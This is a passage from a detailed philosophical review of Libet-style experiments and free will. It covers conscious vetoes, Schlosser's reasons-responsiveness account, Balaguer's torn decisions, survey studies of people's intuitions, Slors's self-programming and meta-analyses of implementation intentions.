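If a decision to move begins unconsciously, a decision not to move presumably does too. The biologist Jerry Coyne makes this point in *New paper on “free won’t” and its relevance to “free will”* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016), arguing that both are decisions and that brain scans might predict either one in advance. If unconscious precursors rule out free will in the decision to act, the same objection applies to the decision to veto the action.

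Libet's own theory strengthens the objection. He believed that the brain needs about half a second of activity to produce awareness of anything. If that applies to a veto made at the last possible moment, 50 ms before the muscle fires, the veto must have started about 550 ms before the muscle fires. This is when the RP begins, and about 400 ms before the person is aware of the urge they are supposedly vetoing.

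Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) looked for such precursors in *There Is No Free Won't*. A coloured circle told participants to press a key at once, to press it after the shortest delay they could manage, or to choose between the two. Choosing to delay stood in for a veto because it gave the experimenters a response time to measure. In 13 people, the scalp signal 150 to 50 ms before the circle appeared was larger on free-choice trials with fast presses than on those with slow presses. Participants did not yet know they would have a choice, so brain activity at that moment seems to have influenced what they chose.

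The title claims more than the experiment can support. Briefly delaying a key press is very different from abandoning an action. The experimenters also didn't know what people had chosen on each trial. They counted the faster half of each person's free presses as "rapid" and the slower half as "delayed", so a slow press counted as a veto even if the person had meant to be quick. Free choices took longer than instructed ones, which suggests that people were still partly deciding after the circle appeared. The earlier activity may therefore have influenced the decision without determining it. Even so, such an influence would make a veto free of unconscious influences seem unlikely.

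Libet had two replies to the objection. He argued that a veto is a control function, which is different from becoming aware of a wish, and that no theory of mind and brain logically requires earlier neural activity to determine a veto. That is true even of identity theory, which holds that mental events are brain events. But logical possibility is weak support for his view. Libet had inferred from the RP that the wish to move begins unconsciously, and he gave no independent reason to think that the brain produces vetoes differently.

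Libet also distinguished awareness from its content. He suggested that unconscious processes might have to come before a person's awareness of deciding to veto, but without determining what the person decides. He cited experiments in which people correctly detected a weak stimulus without being aware of it, and needed about 400 ms more stimulation to become aware. But in those experiments, the content was already in the brain before people became aware of it. Libet's argument requires a decision that no earlier brain activity has specified, and the experiments give no example of that.

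Critics thought this left the veto outside the physical world. Reimer compares Libet's agent to a driver in a self-steering car who can only hit the brakes. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues deny that the veto is immaterial and insist that some region of the cortex must carry it out. But Reimer thinks they keep part of Libet's picture when they compare the RP to a falling row of dominoes from which a person might remove one. On the race model, the stop signals and the go signals they overtake are equally part of the person's brain, so the person isn't a third party who intervenes between them.

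Velmans avoids this problem by arguing, in *Preconscious Free Will*, that a choice can be the person's own even if it starts before awareness. Libet rejected this view, but if it is right, a veto that starts before awareness can also be the person's own.

### Intentions that nobody notices

If intentions can be unconscious, as Mele allows, the brain might form an intention to move and cancel it before the person knows about either. Libet's method would not have detected such cases.

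The duel may have produced some. In the trials with early cancellations, the computer detected preparation, the light changed and the leg stayed still. A participant might have thought "I was just about to press", or might have noticed only that the light was red. The evidence that they cancelled comes from brain signals, which would be the same in either case.

Researchers could easily count too many of these hidden intentions. On the stochastic accumulator model, activity often drifts towards the threshold and falls back without anyone vetoing anything. Activity counts as a cancelled intention only if it is a state that normally leads to movement and something stops it. If experimenters find clear cases without a red light, they will show that people have a capacity to stop themselves that doesn't depend on awareness. A successful veto would then not prove that consciousness had stopped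 the action.

### What a veto would secure

Even if every veto has unconscious precursors, a veto still means that starting to prepare an action doesn't commit a person to it. The woman who found the wallet might begin to slip it into her bag, then see a photograph of the owner's children and stop. Her stopping would have causes, including the photograph, her sympathy and a lot of unconscious brain activity, but without the photograph she would have kept the wallet. She can change course when she notices a reason to, and unconscious precursors threaten that ability only if they would have made her stop, or carry on, regardless of what she saw.

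This would not satisfy Libet, who wanted a conscious step that no unconscious process had determined. It also is not *conscious* control unless noticing an urge makes people more likely to stop when they should. None of these experiments tested that. Researchers could test it by comparing how well people resist urges they have noticed with how well they resist urges they have not.

Even a fully conscious veto would cover only part of what people are responsible for. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (2021) points out that doing the right thing often requires a positive action. If a man sees a stranger collapse in the street and feels no urge to help, he has nothing to veto, but he still ought to call an ambulance.

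## Does free will require that a conscious decision start the action?

Timing experiments can measure how late people become aware of a decision, but they can't establish how early that awareness must come for the action to be free. That standard comes from Premise 4, which holds that a conscious intention must start every free action. If the premise is false, the timing of the readiness potential (RP) matters much less. Schlosser argues that it is false, even granting the sceptic far more unconscious brain activity than anyone has found.

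### The worst case

Many philosophers answer Libet by pointing out that his students had consciously decided to take part, and that this earlier, or "distal", decision guided their movements. Schlosser thinks this may only move the problem to the earlier decision, which could also have an unconscious precursor. He mentions a brain-scanning experiment in which activity predicted which products people would say they would buy. Such hypothetical choices resemble distal decisions more than wrist movements do. He knows of no direct evidence that every decision has such precursors, but he wants an account of free will that would hold even if every decision did. He therefore assumes the worst possible result for the sake of argument.

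In this worst case, every conscious step in every decision has an unconscious precursor that determines it, and this includes the conscious weighing of reasons. Schlosser sets it out in diagrams, which the woman with the wallet can illustrate. Suppose she finds it on a Monday evening, with the owner's address inside. Schlosser's first diagram shows conscious decision-making as a chain that ends in an action:

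R → DD → DP → A

R is her conscious consideration of the reasons: the owner will miss the money, and the house is on her way to work. DD is her distal decision to return the wallet when she passes the house in the morning. DP is her proximal decision, at the gate, to do it now, and A is the action of returning it.

The second diagram adds the brain. Schlosser assumes that a brain event realises each conscious step, which means that the step consists in that event, as a handshake consists in the movements of two hands. An unconscious event comes before each one and determines it:

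| Conscious step | Brain event that realises it | Unconscious precursor |
|---|---|---|
| R: she weighs the reasons | N2 | N1 |
| DD: she decides to return the wallet in the morning | N4 | N3 |
| DP: she decides at the gate to do it now | N6 | N5 |

The brain events run in order from N1 to N6, and N6 leads to B, the bodily movement that realises her action. By the time she starts to think about the owner's lost money, N1 has already made it inevitable that she will.

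In the worst case, Libet's argument would apply to every decision anyone makes. Even his students' conscious decision to join the experiment would have come late. Schlosser thinks free will depends instead on whether the whole sequence would change if the person's reasons changed, which he represents in his third diagram.

### Choosing differently for a reason

Schlosser holds that a person acts freely if nobody coerces or interferes with her and she is able to do otherwise. Compatibilists have traditionally said that she could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to. But this condition can be met even if she was unable to choose otherwise. For example, a man terrified of dogs would walk past a barking dog if he chose to, but his terror may prevent him from choosing to.

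Schlosser therefore adds conditions on choosing. A person is able to do otherwise if and only if:

- (a) she would do otherwise if she intended to, other things being equal; and
- (b) she is able to intend to do otherwise.

Condition (b) holds exactly when there is a pattern of possible situations, close to the actual one, in which:

- (c) there is reason to do otherwise;
- (d) she decides to do otherwise because she recognises that reason, other things being equal; and
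- (e) her decisions show at least a minimal degree of rational consistency.

The phrase "other things being equal" sets aside cases in which somebody would step in to stop her. The idea of a pattern comes largely from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A single situation in which she chose differently wouldn't be enough to show that she responds to reasons, because it could be a fluke. If a voter would reject a candidate on learning that he had taken bribes from three companies, but would still vote for him on learning of bribes from four, she isn't really responding to the bribery. But requiring her to respond to every good reason would be too strict, since people sometimes freely do what they know to be unwise.

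The woman with the wallet can meet all these conditions in the worst case. Suppose the wallet had also contained a letter showing that the owner had just moved to another city. Her eyes would have taken in the letter, putting her brain in a different state (N1*) before she began to think about what to do. That state would have led her to think about the new address (N2*), decide to post the wallet (N4*), and hand it over at the post office the next day (B*). Every conscious step would still have come late, and an unconscious event would still have determined it. But she would have acted differently because she had a different reason. If the letter had named some other city, she would have posted the wallet there.

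By contrast, a woman with a compulsion to steal would keep any wallet, whatever she found inside. The delay between brain activity and awareness might be the same in both women, or even shorter in the compulsive one. Yet only the first woman can adjust what she does to the facts, and measuring the delay could not reveal this difference. That is a strong reason to doubt that the delay makes people unfree.

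There is also ordinary evidence that people meet Schlosser's conditions. Libet's students flexed their wrists because he had asked them to, and would presumably have bent a knee if he had asked for that. Schlosser points out that most experiments depend on people responding to instructions in this way. Researchers who randomly assign people to one set of instructions assume that the same people would have followed the other set.

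Schlosser's account already allows conscious intentions to be among the causes of actions. He argues that anyone who wants conscious initiation to add more than this has to suppose that the conscious self, or its choice, causes things without itself being caused. If a person with this power could not respond to reasons, their acts would be random and spontaneous, and they would have no recognisable control over them. Initiation is therefore not enough by itself, but it could still add something for a person who also responds to reasons, which is the combination most defenders of initiation want.

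### Deciding when to decide

Libet's requirement that free actions start consciously may also be impossible to meet. The philosopher Neil Levy made this objection in 2005. Pereboom and Caruso endorse it in *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism* and quote his central point, that "exercising this kind of control would require that we control our control system".

People control their actions by making decisions. Suppose a woman decides at eight o'clock to return a lost wallet, and suppose she controls this decision only if she consciously brought it about. Then she must have decided a little earlier, say at a minute to eight, to make it. If she has to control that earlier decision in the same way, she needs a still earlier one, and so on. Either she made infinitely many decisions, or she made at least one without first consciously deciding to make it. Also, if she had already decided at a minute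 to eight that she would decide to return the wallet, she would have had nothing left to decide at eight.

If Levy is right, this kind of control is impossible whatever the brain does, so the RP isn't needed to show that people lack it. According to the blog Conscious Entities, Levy is not much worried by Libet's timing anyway, since one would expect people to become aware of an intention slightly after forming it.

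A defender of premise 4 can avoid the regress by requiring only that a conscious decision start the *action*, whatever caused the decision. Libet's own condition was of this kind. It concerned only when the intention comes, and brains could in principle meet it.

But if unconscious causes are allowed to produce the decision, it is not obvious why they must not be specific to one action half a second before it. The best answer is that the choice should stay open until the person is aware of making it. Libertarians think this is necessary, but compatibilists like Schlosser do not.

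### Choices that stay open

Balaguer (2019), in *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, defends a libertarian view that applies to fairly few choices. He concentrates on what he calls torn decisions, in which a person has reasons for several options, feels torn about which is best, and chooses without resolving the conflict. For example, someone living in her favourite city is offered a job at the institution where she has always wanted to work, but it is in a city she hates. She deliberates for a week, still feels completely torn, and has to answer today.

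Balaguer sees no point in wanting every decision to be open in this way. If all her reasons favoured the new job, she should be glad to let them determine her choice. But when her reasons favour two options equally, anything that determines the outcome must lie outside her conscious reasons and thought. He therefore thinks torn decisions are free in the libertarian sense if, at the moment of choice, the tied options really are about equally likely and nothing else significantly influences which she picks.

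The standard objection is that a choice like this would be a matter of chance. Balaguer replies that a conscious decision is a brain event. If nothing earlier settles whether she takes the job, the event that settles it is her conscious decision, and he thinks this gives her authorship of the choice.

Neuroscientific findings could threaten this view much more easily than Schlosser's, but Balaguer argues that existing data do not undermine it. The RP may help to bring about a decision without influencing which option the person chooses. Her choice could still be free even if it were certain in advance that she would decide today and would choose one of the two jobs, as long as it was not settled which one.

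The brain scans by Soon and colleagues look more threatening to free will, because activity predicted which of two buttons people would press. Balaguer suggests that some participants, perhaps 20%, unconsciously planned a button in advance although they were trying to be spontaneous, just as it is hard not to think of a number when told that you will have to pick one in a minute. If the scans revealed all of those plans and predictions of the other choices were no better than chance, the predictions would be right in 20% + (half of 80%) = 60% of cases, about the accuracy that Soon and colleagues reported. The other 80% of choices could therefore have been completely open.

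The same 60% would also appear if one button had a 60% chance of being pressed in *every* choice. Those choices wouldn't be open in Balaguer's full sense, but they wouldn't be determined either. The scans don't show which explanation is right. They also didn't test torn decisions, because choosing a button is like choosing between identical cans of soup, and Balaguer himself puts choices between indistinguishable options in a separate class, in which nobody feels torn. He claims only that the evidence doesn't count against his view, and accepts that the existence of open torn decisions is a highly controversial hypothesis that would need its own evidence.

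The philosophers Eddy Nahmias and Adina Roskies have argued that neuroscience can't establish the kind of determinism that would rule out libertarian free will, because that is a claim about the whole universe or its fundamental physics. Fischborn (2016), in *Libet-Style Experiments, Neuroscience, and Libertarian Free Will*, answers that a much smaller discovery would be enough. If one type of brain event were always followed by a decision to press the right button, nobody who had that brain event could decide otherwise. If every choice followed some event of this sort, nobody could ever choose otherwise. Soon's experiment is far from showing this, since a pattern that predicts the right button correctly 60% of the time is followed by the left button the other 40%. John-Dylan Haynes has proposed a better test, in which researchers would predict people's decisions as they develop and ask them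 to do the opposite.

Fischborn's general claim, that some determining brain event precedes every choice, closely matches Schlosser's worst case. If scientists ever established it, it would rule out Balaguer's kind of freedom but not Schlosser's. But Balaguer does not need premise 4 as stated. He allows unconscious processes to start the sequence leading to an action, provided that the conscious decision settles the outcome.

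### Sceptics who reject the timing argument

Pereboom and Caruso deny free will, but they think the argument against it from Libet's results fails. They accept Levy's regress argument and the suggestion that the RP may reflect an urge.

Pereboom and Caruso argue that nobody ever has the control required for what philosophers call basic desert. A person deserves blame in this sense if she deserves it simply because she did something she understood to be wrong, whether or not blaming her would do any good.

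Pereboom and Caruso argue against compatibilists by comparing ordinary causes with manipulation. Suppose that neuroscientists had secretly shaped the woman's brain so that she would weigh reasons normally and, on finding this wallet, decide to keep it. She might meet all of Schlosser's conditions, yet it seems unfair to say that she deserves blame. Pereboom and Caruso see no relevant difference between this manipulation and her upbringing, which she didn't control either. Schlosser notes that manipulation might destroy a person's responsiveness to reasons, and that if it doesn't, his account would need further conditions on how she acquired her beliefs and desires. Such conditions are hard to write, because they must rule out the neuroscientists' manipulation without also ruling out the influence of parents, teachers and genes.

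Pereboom and Caruso argue against libertarians like Balaguer that if an agent's reasons leave her equally likely to take either of two jobs, nothing about her settles which one she takes. Balaguer answers that the event that settles it is her own decision. This locates the choice in her but leaves open whether she controlled which way it went. Some libertarians answer that the agent herself, and not any event in her, causes the decision. Pereboom and Caruso grant that this would supply the missing control, but they don't think it can be reconciled with our best physical theories.

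Both of these sceptical arguments concern where decisions ultimately come from, so a conscious decision at the start of every action would not answer them. Premise 4 also requires more than either Schlosser or Balaguer thinks free will needs, which leaves it weak.

### A pedal that isn't connected

Libet's critics can't as easily dismiss a weaker premise, that free will requires conscious decision-making to play *some* role in producing actions. According to the philosopher Stephen Morris, philosophers tend to believe this. Pereboom and Caruso, following Nahmias, draw the same distinction. Nearly everyone who believes in free will accepts that free actions have some unconscious causes, but it would be worrying if *all* the relevant causes were unconscious.

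In Schlosser's worst case, shown in his second diagram, the chain still runs through the events that realise the conscious steps, so the agent's weighing of reasons (N2) helps to bring about her decision (N4). In a more extreme version, N1 would lead directly to N3, N3 to N5, and N5 to the movement, with each conscious step as a side branch. This would be a version of the common-cause hypothesis, on which one unconscious process produces both the conscious thought of acting and the action. Balaguer draws a simpler diagram of the same kind and agrees that such an arrangement would undermine freedom.

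In the redrawn diagram, her actions could still vary with her reasons. The letter in the wallet would change N1, which would change both what she thought and what she did. So Schlosser's conditions alone don't guarantee that consciousness contributes anything, unless "recognising" a reason in condition (d) has to be conscious. He believes that conscious intentions affect behaviour, and cites evidence for this, but that claim is separate from his account of the ability to do otherwise.

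Ota (2020), in *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, thinks that even the sequence Libet described would threaten free will if experimenters established it, because our experience of starting our movements consciously would then be inaccurate.

If we are wrong to think that conscious decisions start our actions, much depends on whether they still help cause them. A driver may believe that her foot works the brakes directly, when in fact the pedal sends a signal to a computer. She is wrong about the mechanism, but the car still stops because she presses the pedal. People are in a similar position if conscious decisions are a late link in the chain that leads to action, as in Schlosser's worst case. On the common-cause hypothesis, a conscious decision is instead like a pedal that is connected to nothing and goes down whenever the car brakes by itself.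 A delay between brain activity and awareness is not enough to establish that hypothesis.

### What people without philosophical training think

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, examined whether people would still call an action free if consciousness did nothing. The study put versions of this question to three groups recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants read a short story and rated statements such as "he did so of his own free will" from 1 to 6, with higher numbers for stronger agreement.

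In the first experiment, 166 people read about Jim, who punches Larry in a bar after losing $100 to him at darts. Jim has a neurological defect that stops him from being conscious of anything on his right side, although his brain still processes it and he can touch objects there accurately while feeling that he is guessing. In one version Larry stands on the side Jim consciously sees, and in the other on his blind side. Shepherd also varied Jim's character, making him either a proud brawler with "KILL" tattooed on his fist or a pacifist who taught conflict resolution.

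The second experiment, with 144 people, used a different defect. Jim now had no conscious control over his left hand, which would sometimes unbutton his shirt while his right hand was buttoning it. He punched Larry with either his left hand or his right. In the third experiment, 179 people read about a machine called Sal that looked and behaved exactly like a human. Sal saw a man leave his wallet in a coffee shop, and either returned it or stole it. Some participants read that such machines had conscious experiences and deliberated consciously, and others read that they did not.

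| Story | Average free-will rating, conscious version | Average free-will rating, nonconscious version |
|---|---|---|
| Violent Jim, seen or blind side | 5.64 | 4.17 |
| Peaceful Jim, seen or blind side | 5.06 | 4.21 |
| Violent Jim, controlled or uncontrolled hand | 5.80 | 2.91 |
| Peaceful Jim, controlled or uncontrolled hand | 5.37 | 2.14 |
| Sal the machine, wallet returned or stolen | 4.98 | 2.97 |

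Consciousness raised the ratings in every comparison. Jim's character made no significant difference in the first experiment, and in the second it made a much smaller difference than consciousness did. Whether Sal returned the wallet or stole it made no difference. In earlier studies, Shepherd also found that consciousness affected people's judgements of free will more than determinism did.

The first two experiments are hard to interpret. Of the 99 people who read the blind-side story, 40 did not accept it as written and said that Jim was aware of punching Larry. Among the other 59, the average rating was 3.85, still slightly on the side of free will. In the second experiment, the left hand acts against Jim's wishes, so people may have denied him free will because the hand didn't respond to *his* reasons, or because they thought that the hand, not Jim, had thrown the punch. Schlosser could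 agree with either judgement.

Sal is a more serious problem for Schlosser. A machine that behaves exactly like a human being should respond to reasons as well as a human being does, yet people denied that the nonconscious version had free will. However, only 68 of the 94 people asked about it agreed at least somewhat that the description made sense.

None of these stories tests premise 4. Jim and Sal either have the relevant kind of consciousness or lack it, and no version describes an action that begins unconsciously and then passes through a conscious decision. Nahmias (2015) reports a study that comes closer in *Why We Have Free Will*. Hundreds of students at Georgia State University read about Jill, who wears a brain-scanning cap for a month in the distant future. Neuroscientists use her earlier brain activity to correctly predict everything she thinks and does, even when she tries to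 trick them. More than 80% of the students thought such technology was possible, but 87% said Jill still had free will.

Nahmias suspects that these students took the scanner to be recording Jill's conscious reasoning, which the story didn't rule out. If he is right, they did not accept something like Schlosser's worst case, although their answers seem to suggest it, and the two sets of results are consistent. People still attribute free will when brain activity predicts a conscious choice, but not when consciousness plays no part in the action.

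Intuitions of this kind can't prove a theory of free will. Shepherd gives them weight because philosophers constantly appeal to what seems obvious, and because the concept belongs to ordinary practices of praise and blame, so a theory that ignored those practices might be about something else. He also accepts that a good argument can justify departing from common sense, and his own data show why that might be necessary. People thought violent Jim deserved more blame than peaceful Jim for a punch thrown by a hand that neither could control, and Shepherd suspects that a wish to blame violent Jim distorted their answers. Schlosser adds that different examples can produce inconsistent intuitions. So the experiments are decent evidence that most people connect free will with consciousness, but not that they expect consciousness to come first.

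### Knowing what one is doing

Levy's later work gives a reason why consciousness could matter even if it doesn't start an action. As Shepherd describes it, Levy argues that attitudes a person isn't conscious of don't connect properly with the rest of what she believes and values, so acting on them doesn't express her own view of what matters. On this account, a person is responsible for an action only if she is conscious of the facts that make it good or bad.

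Sleepwalking makes this plausible. In 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove 14 miles to his parents-in-law's home, apparently asleep, and killed his mother-in-law. A court acquitted him. Parks seems to be excused because he was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person who was begging him to stop, so he could not respond to those facts in light of what he cared about. It would be strange to excuse him because his arm movements started before he was aware of them, since that may be true of everybody's arm movements.

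A 2022 proposal moves consciousness even further from the start of the action. It begins with a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a climber holding another man on a rope consciously intends to let go to rid himself of the weight. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens by accident. His conscious intention caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally, so a conscious cause is not enough for control. It doesn't seem necessary either, since a cyclist who stops at a red light acts for a reason without first making a conscious decision.

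On this proposal, a person controls an action when she understands, while doing it, what she is doing and why. The proposal draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that the reason for an action is often a larger action that it is part of. A cook who is cutting an onion can say at once that she is making soup, without having to watch her hands and work it out. On Anscombe's view, this knowledge is the cause of what she does. The climber lacked such knowledge when his grip failed. Libet's students had it, because they knew that they were flexing their wrists to take part in an experiment, regardless of when each movement began.

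This fits ordinary judgements about control better than premise 4 does, but experimental findings can still challenge it. Balaguer lists findings that people often don't know why they acted, and sometimes invent reasons without realising it. When that happens, the person's understanding comes after the action and can't have guided it. The cook is in a better position because, before she picked up the knife, she could have said that she was making soup.

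## Can a conscious plan control actions that are triggered unconsciously?

Awareness can also come long before an action. A driver may decide on Monday how she will react to yellow traffic lights and then, on Thursday, react to one without thinking. According to Premise 5, awareness gives a person control over an action only if it initiates that action. If so, Monday's decision gives the driver no control over her reaction on Thursday, because something else triggers it. That sounds wrong, and Slors has tried to explain why.

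### Wiring the switch

In Slors's example, a driver gets an expensive fine and consciously resolves to brake at yellow lights instead of speeding up. Suppose a light turns yellow a few days later, and her foot moves to the brake before she has thought about it.

To describe what the resolution did, Slors borrows a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. When someone flips a switch and a bulb lights up, flipping the switch is the triggering cause. But it has that effect only because somebody earlier connected the switch, the bulb and a power supply, and this wiring is the structuring cause. The immediate effect of the wiring was only a disposition for the bulb to light if somebody flipped the switch.

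The driver's resolution is like the wiring. The yellow light triggers her braking on Thursday, and the resolution explains why yellow lights now make her brake when they used to make her accelerate. Slors thinks it extremely unlikely that an unbroken causal chain of brain events runs from the resolution to the movement of her foot. Instead, the resolution changed how she responds to yellow lights, which Slors calls self-programming, and the change lasted until she met one.

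Suppose a recording showed that her motor cortex began to prepare the movement before she knew she was braking. Even so, she would have sped up if she had never made the resolution. Her conscious decision would therefore have affected an action it didn't initiate, which premise 5 rules out. This control is fairly coarse, though, because she decided what to do at yellow lights in general. If a lorry is close behind her this time, braking may be a mistake, and the resolution does nothing to prevent it.

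Advertisers and driving instructors also leave people with automatic responses, so Slors needs to say which ones count as the person's own doing. He requires an intention that the person consciously formed rather than merely noticed, and conscious deliberation must have played a non-redundant part in forming it. This makes the account weak as a reply to sceptics, since an epiphenomenalist denies that consciousness ever plays such a part. Slors shows how a conscious plan could control an automatic action, but only experiments can show whether this actually happens.

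The answer matters because people do most things without much thought. In *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action*, Schlosser mentions an estimate by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues that people consciously control only about 5% of their behaviour. If actions had to be consciously controlled to be intentional, people would do very little intentionally. Schlosser argues that an automatic action can be derivatively intentional, provided the person formed the habit behind it in the right way.

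### What the students had agreed to

Libet's students had also made a resolution when they agreed to take part. Slors, like many philosophers since Daniel Dennett in 1991, thinks this was the conscious intention that mattered. It disposed the students to respond to an internal trigger rather than an external one such as a traffic light. On Schurger's stochastic accumulator model, the trigger may have been a random fluctuation in brain activity. Similar fluctuations presumably occur in people who have never heard of the experiment, but don't make them move their wrists because they haven't formed that intention.

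Pacherie (2006), in *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions*, suggests two ways the agreement could have had this effect. It may have produced urges to move or, if such urges come and go anyway, it may have strengthened them by drawing the students' attention to them.

The agreement determined what the students did. It left open only the exact moment of each movement, which mattered to nobody except Libet.

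### How much can be unconscious

Slors doesn't think that a consciously planned action is conscious from start to finish. He lists four stages at which unconscious processes contribute:

1. People deliberate using desires, memories and beliefs that they already have, often without knowing where these came from. The driver didn't choose to dislike fines.
2. Parts of the deliberation may be unconscious as well. In an experiment that Karl Marbe published in 1901, trained observers lifted two small weights and judged which was heavier. They could describe feeling the weights and reaching a verdict, but not the act of judging.
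3. A plan has to last until it is time to act. Someone who intends to catch the five o'clock train keeps track of the time in the back of her mind, and if she loses track completely, the disposition disappears.
4. The trigger can work without any conscious thought, as the yellow light did.

Critics of Marbe's result suggested that judging was conscious but too quick to notice. In 1905, Henry Watt tested this by asking people to answer a word such as "wolf" with a related one, such as "animal", while concentrating on the moment they searched for the answer. The participants found nothing to describe, because the answer just appeared. Slors admits that such old introspective reports might not count as science today. But if the reports are right, even careful deliberation may consist of conscious questions and conscious answers with something unconscious in between.

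### From a plan to a movement

People often make plans in words, but muscles don't respond to words. Pacherie explains how plans become movements by dividing intentions into three levels. Suppose a man intends to get rid of an armchair he inherited from his uncle. This distal intention specifies a kind of action, but not when or how he will do it. It also identifies the chair by its history, which nobody can see by looking at the chair.

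To act, he has to recognise that the chair he inherited is the red one by the fireplace. He can then form a proximal intention to move *that* chair now. His motor system needs the chair's position, size and shape, rather than its colour or history, in a form that specifies how far to reach and how wide to open the hands. Pacherie calls this third level a motor intention. Each level takes its goal from the one before, but represents it differently.

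A proximal intention starts an action and also lets the person monitor its progress and side effects. Pacherie imagines wanting to surprise a friend by being on time for once. She then realizes that this would mean speeding through crowded streets, and gives up the idea. The driver with a lorry behind her could correct her braking in the same way if she had enough time.

A person may not have enough time to stop an action that is triggered unconsciously, because conscious checks work only at the speed of conscious thought. In an experiment by Yves Rossetti and colleagues, participants pointed at a green target that sometimes jumped or changed colour as they began to move. They were told to follow the target if it jumped, but to stop if it changed colour, even if it also jumped. When it did both, participants whose movements fell within a window of about 200 to 290 ms followed the target instead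 of stopping. A conscious plan can therefore fail when an automatic correction is faster than the planned response.

Control can also pass from automatic processes to conscious ones. Pacherie describes experiments in which people drew a line to a target without seeing their hand, while a computer shifted the visible line to one side. They corrected for small shifts automatically and didn't realise that their hand was moving in a different direction from the line. When the shift passed about 14° on average, they noticed it and began to compensate deliberately.

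Some actions begin without a distal or proximal intention. A heavy smoker struggling with a difficult argument may light a cigarette without noticing. Pacherie thinks that if he notices halfway through and decides to carry on, a proximal intention now controls an action that it didn't start. This is a counterexample to premise 5 on a scale of seconds, provided that the decision affects what he does next.

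### Do plans change what people do?

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on resolutions like the driver's. Peter Gollwitzer distinguished a goal intention, such as "I want to eat more vegetables", from an implementation intention, which names a situation and a response, such as "If I eat in the canteen, then I will order a salad". Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe these if-then plans as strongly linking an action to a particular opportunity, which delegates control over starting the action to that opportunity. This is very close to Slors's idea of a structuring cause.

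Experimenters test such plans by asking some people to make one and comparing their behavior with that of others. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* describes a 2000 study by Sheeran and Orbell of 114 women at a medical practice in rural England. The planning group specified when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening. Within three months of being invited, 92% of that group had attended, compared with 69% of the control group. Both groups were already keen to go, so planning helped women act on an existing desire.

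The benefit of planning can be much smaller. Nickerson and Rogers studied 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Callers asked some of them what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among people on the call list and 42.9% among those not on it. Many people on the list never answered the phone, and the estimated gain among those who did was 4.1 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from the reminder rather than the plan, since the comparison group got no call.

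Researchers combine results like these using an effect size called *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average *d* of 0.65. In 2024, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer combined 642 tests in *The when and how of planning* and found a smaller average of 0.36. That figure includes effects on thoughts and feelings, and the average for behaviour alone was 0.27.

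Even 0.36 may be too high, because journals tend to publish successful experiments. The Behavioral Scientist reports that one correction for this left the overall average almost unchanged, at 0.35, while another cut it to 0.15. The newest meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, covers 42 studies with 12,957 participants and also reports a small-to-medium effect.

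If-then plans mostly help people carry out intentions they already have. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) tested whether changing people's intentions changes what they do. People who intend to exercise usually exercise more, but liking exercise might explain both the intention and the behaviour. Webb and Sheeran therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

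Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, report that in 15 other experiments from the same meta-analysis, the treatment barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. So some of the 0.36 change in behaviour probably came about in other ways, such as by making people more confident. If the two sets of experiments are otherwise similar, which is far from certain, changed intentions account for slightly less than half of the 0.36. Still, treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more (a correlation of 0.57). A later meta-analysis of 11 experiments on exercise found a weaker effect, where intentions changed by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15.

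The last column of the next table gives a rough idea of what these numbers mean, assuming that 50 out of 100 people would reach some goal without the treatment and that results follow a bell curve.

| Treatment | *d* | People out of 100 who reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| If-then plans, 94 tests | 0.65 | 74 |
| If-then plans, 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64 |
| If-then plans, behaviour only | 0.27 | 61 |
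| If-then plans, all outcomes, strictest correction | 0.15 | 56 |
| Strengthened intentions, effect on behaviour | 0.36 | 64 |
| Treatments that barely changed intentions, effect on behaviour | 0.20 | 58 |

Most people in these experiments would have done the same thing with or without the treatment. But even a small effect refutes premise 5 if it comes from conscious planning.

The effects also depend on whether intentions last, which fits Slors's third stage. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among those with less stable ones.

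### One process behind both the thought and the action

Wegner proposed instead that people usually do what they have just thought of doing because the thought and the action have the same unconscious source. On this common-cause hypothesis, people mistake the thought for the cause because it comes first. According to Bonn's *Re-conceptualizing free will for the 21st century* (2013), Wegner held that people infer that they willed an action when a matching thought came just before it and they see no other obvious cause.

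Wegner's main evidence comes from cases where people are wrong about what they are doing. In facilitated communication, a helper holds the hand of someone who has difficulty speaking, such as a person with autism, while that person types. Clients who had hardly communicated before seemed to write whole sentences. Researchers discovered that the helpers were controlling the typing without realising it. In another case, a person counting a metronome's clicks unknowingly made tiny hand movements in time with them.

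Wegner and Thalia Wheatley produced the opposite mistake in a 1999 experiment. A participant and the experimenters' accomplice wore headphones and jointly used a mouse to move a cursor around a screen showing about fifty small objects. On some trials, the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. Participants rated these stops as more "intended" if they had heard the object's name shortly beforehand.

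These experiments show that the feeling of willing an action can be wrong, but Pacherie points out that they don't show it is always wrong. The participants may have mistaken a thought about an object for an intention to stop there, and they were at least right that they had been moving the mouse. Wegner generalized from such errors by claiming that "it has to be one way or the other": either automatic actions are oddities in a life that conscious will generally controls, or automatic processes lie behind everything.

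Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, sees no good reason to think we must choose between conscious intentions and automatic processes when explaining actions. The two could produce many actions together, as they do in Slors's example of the driver.

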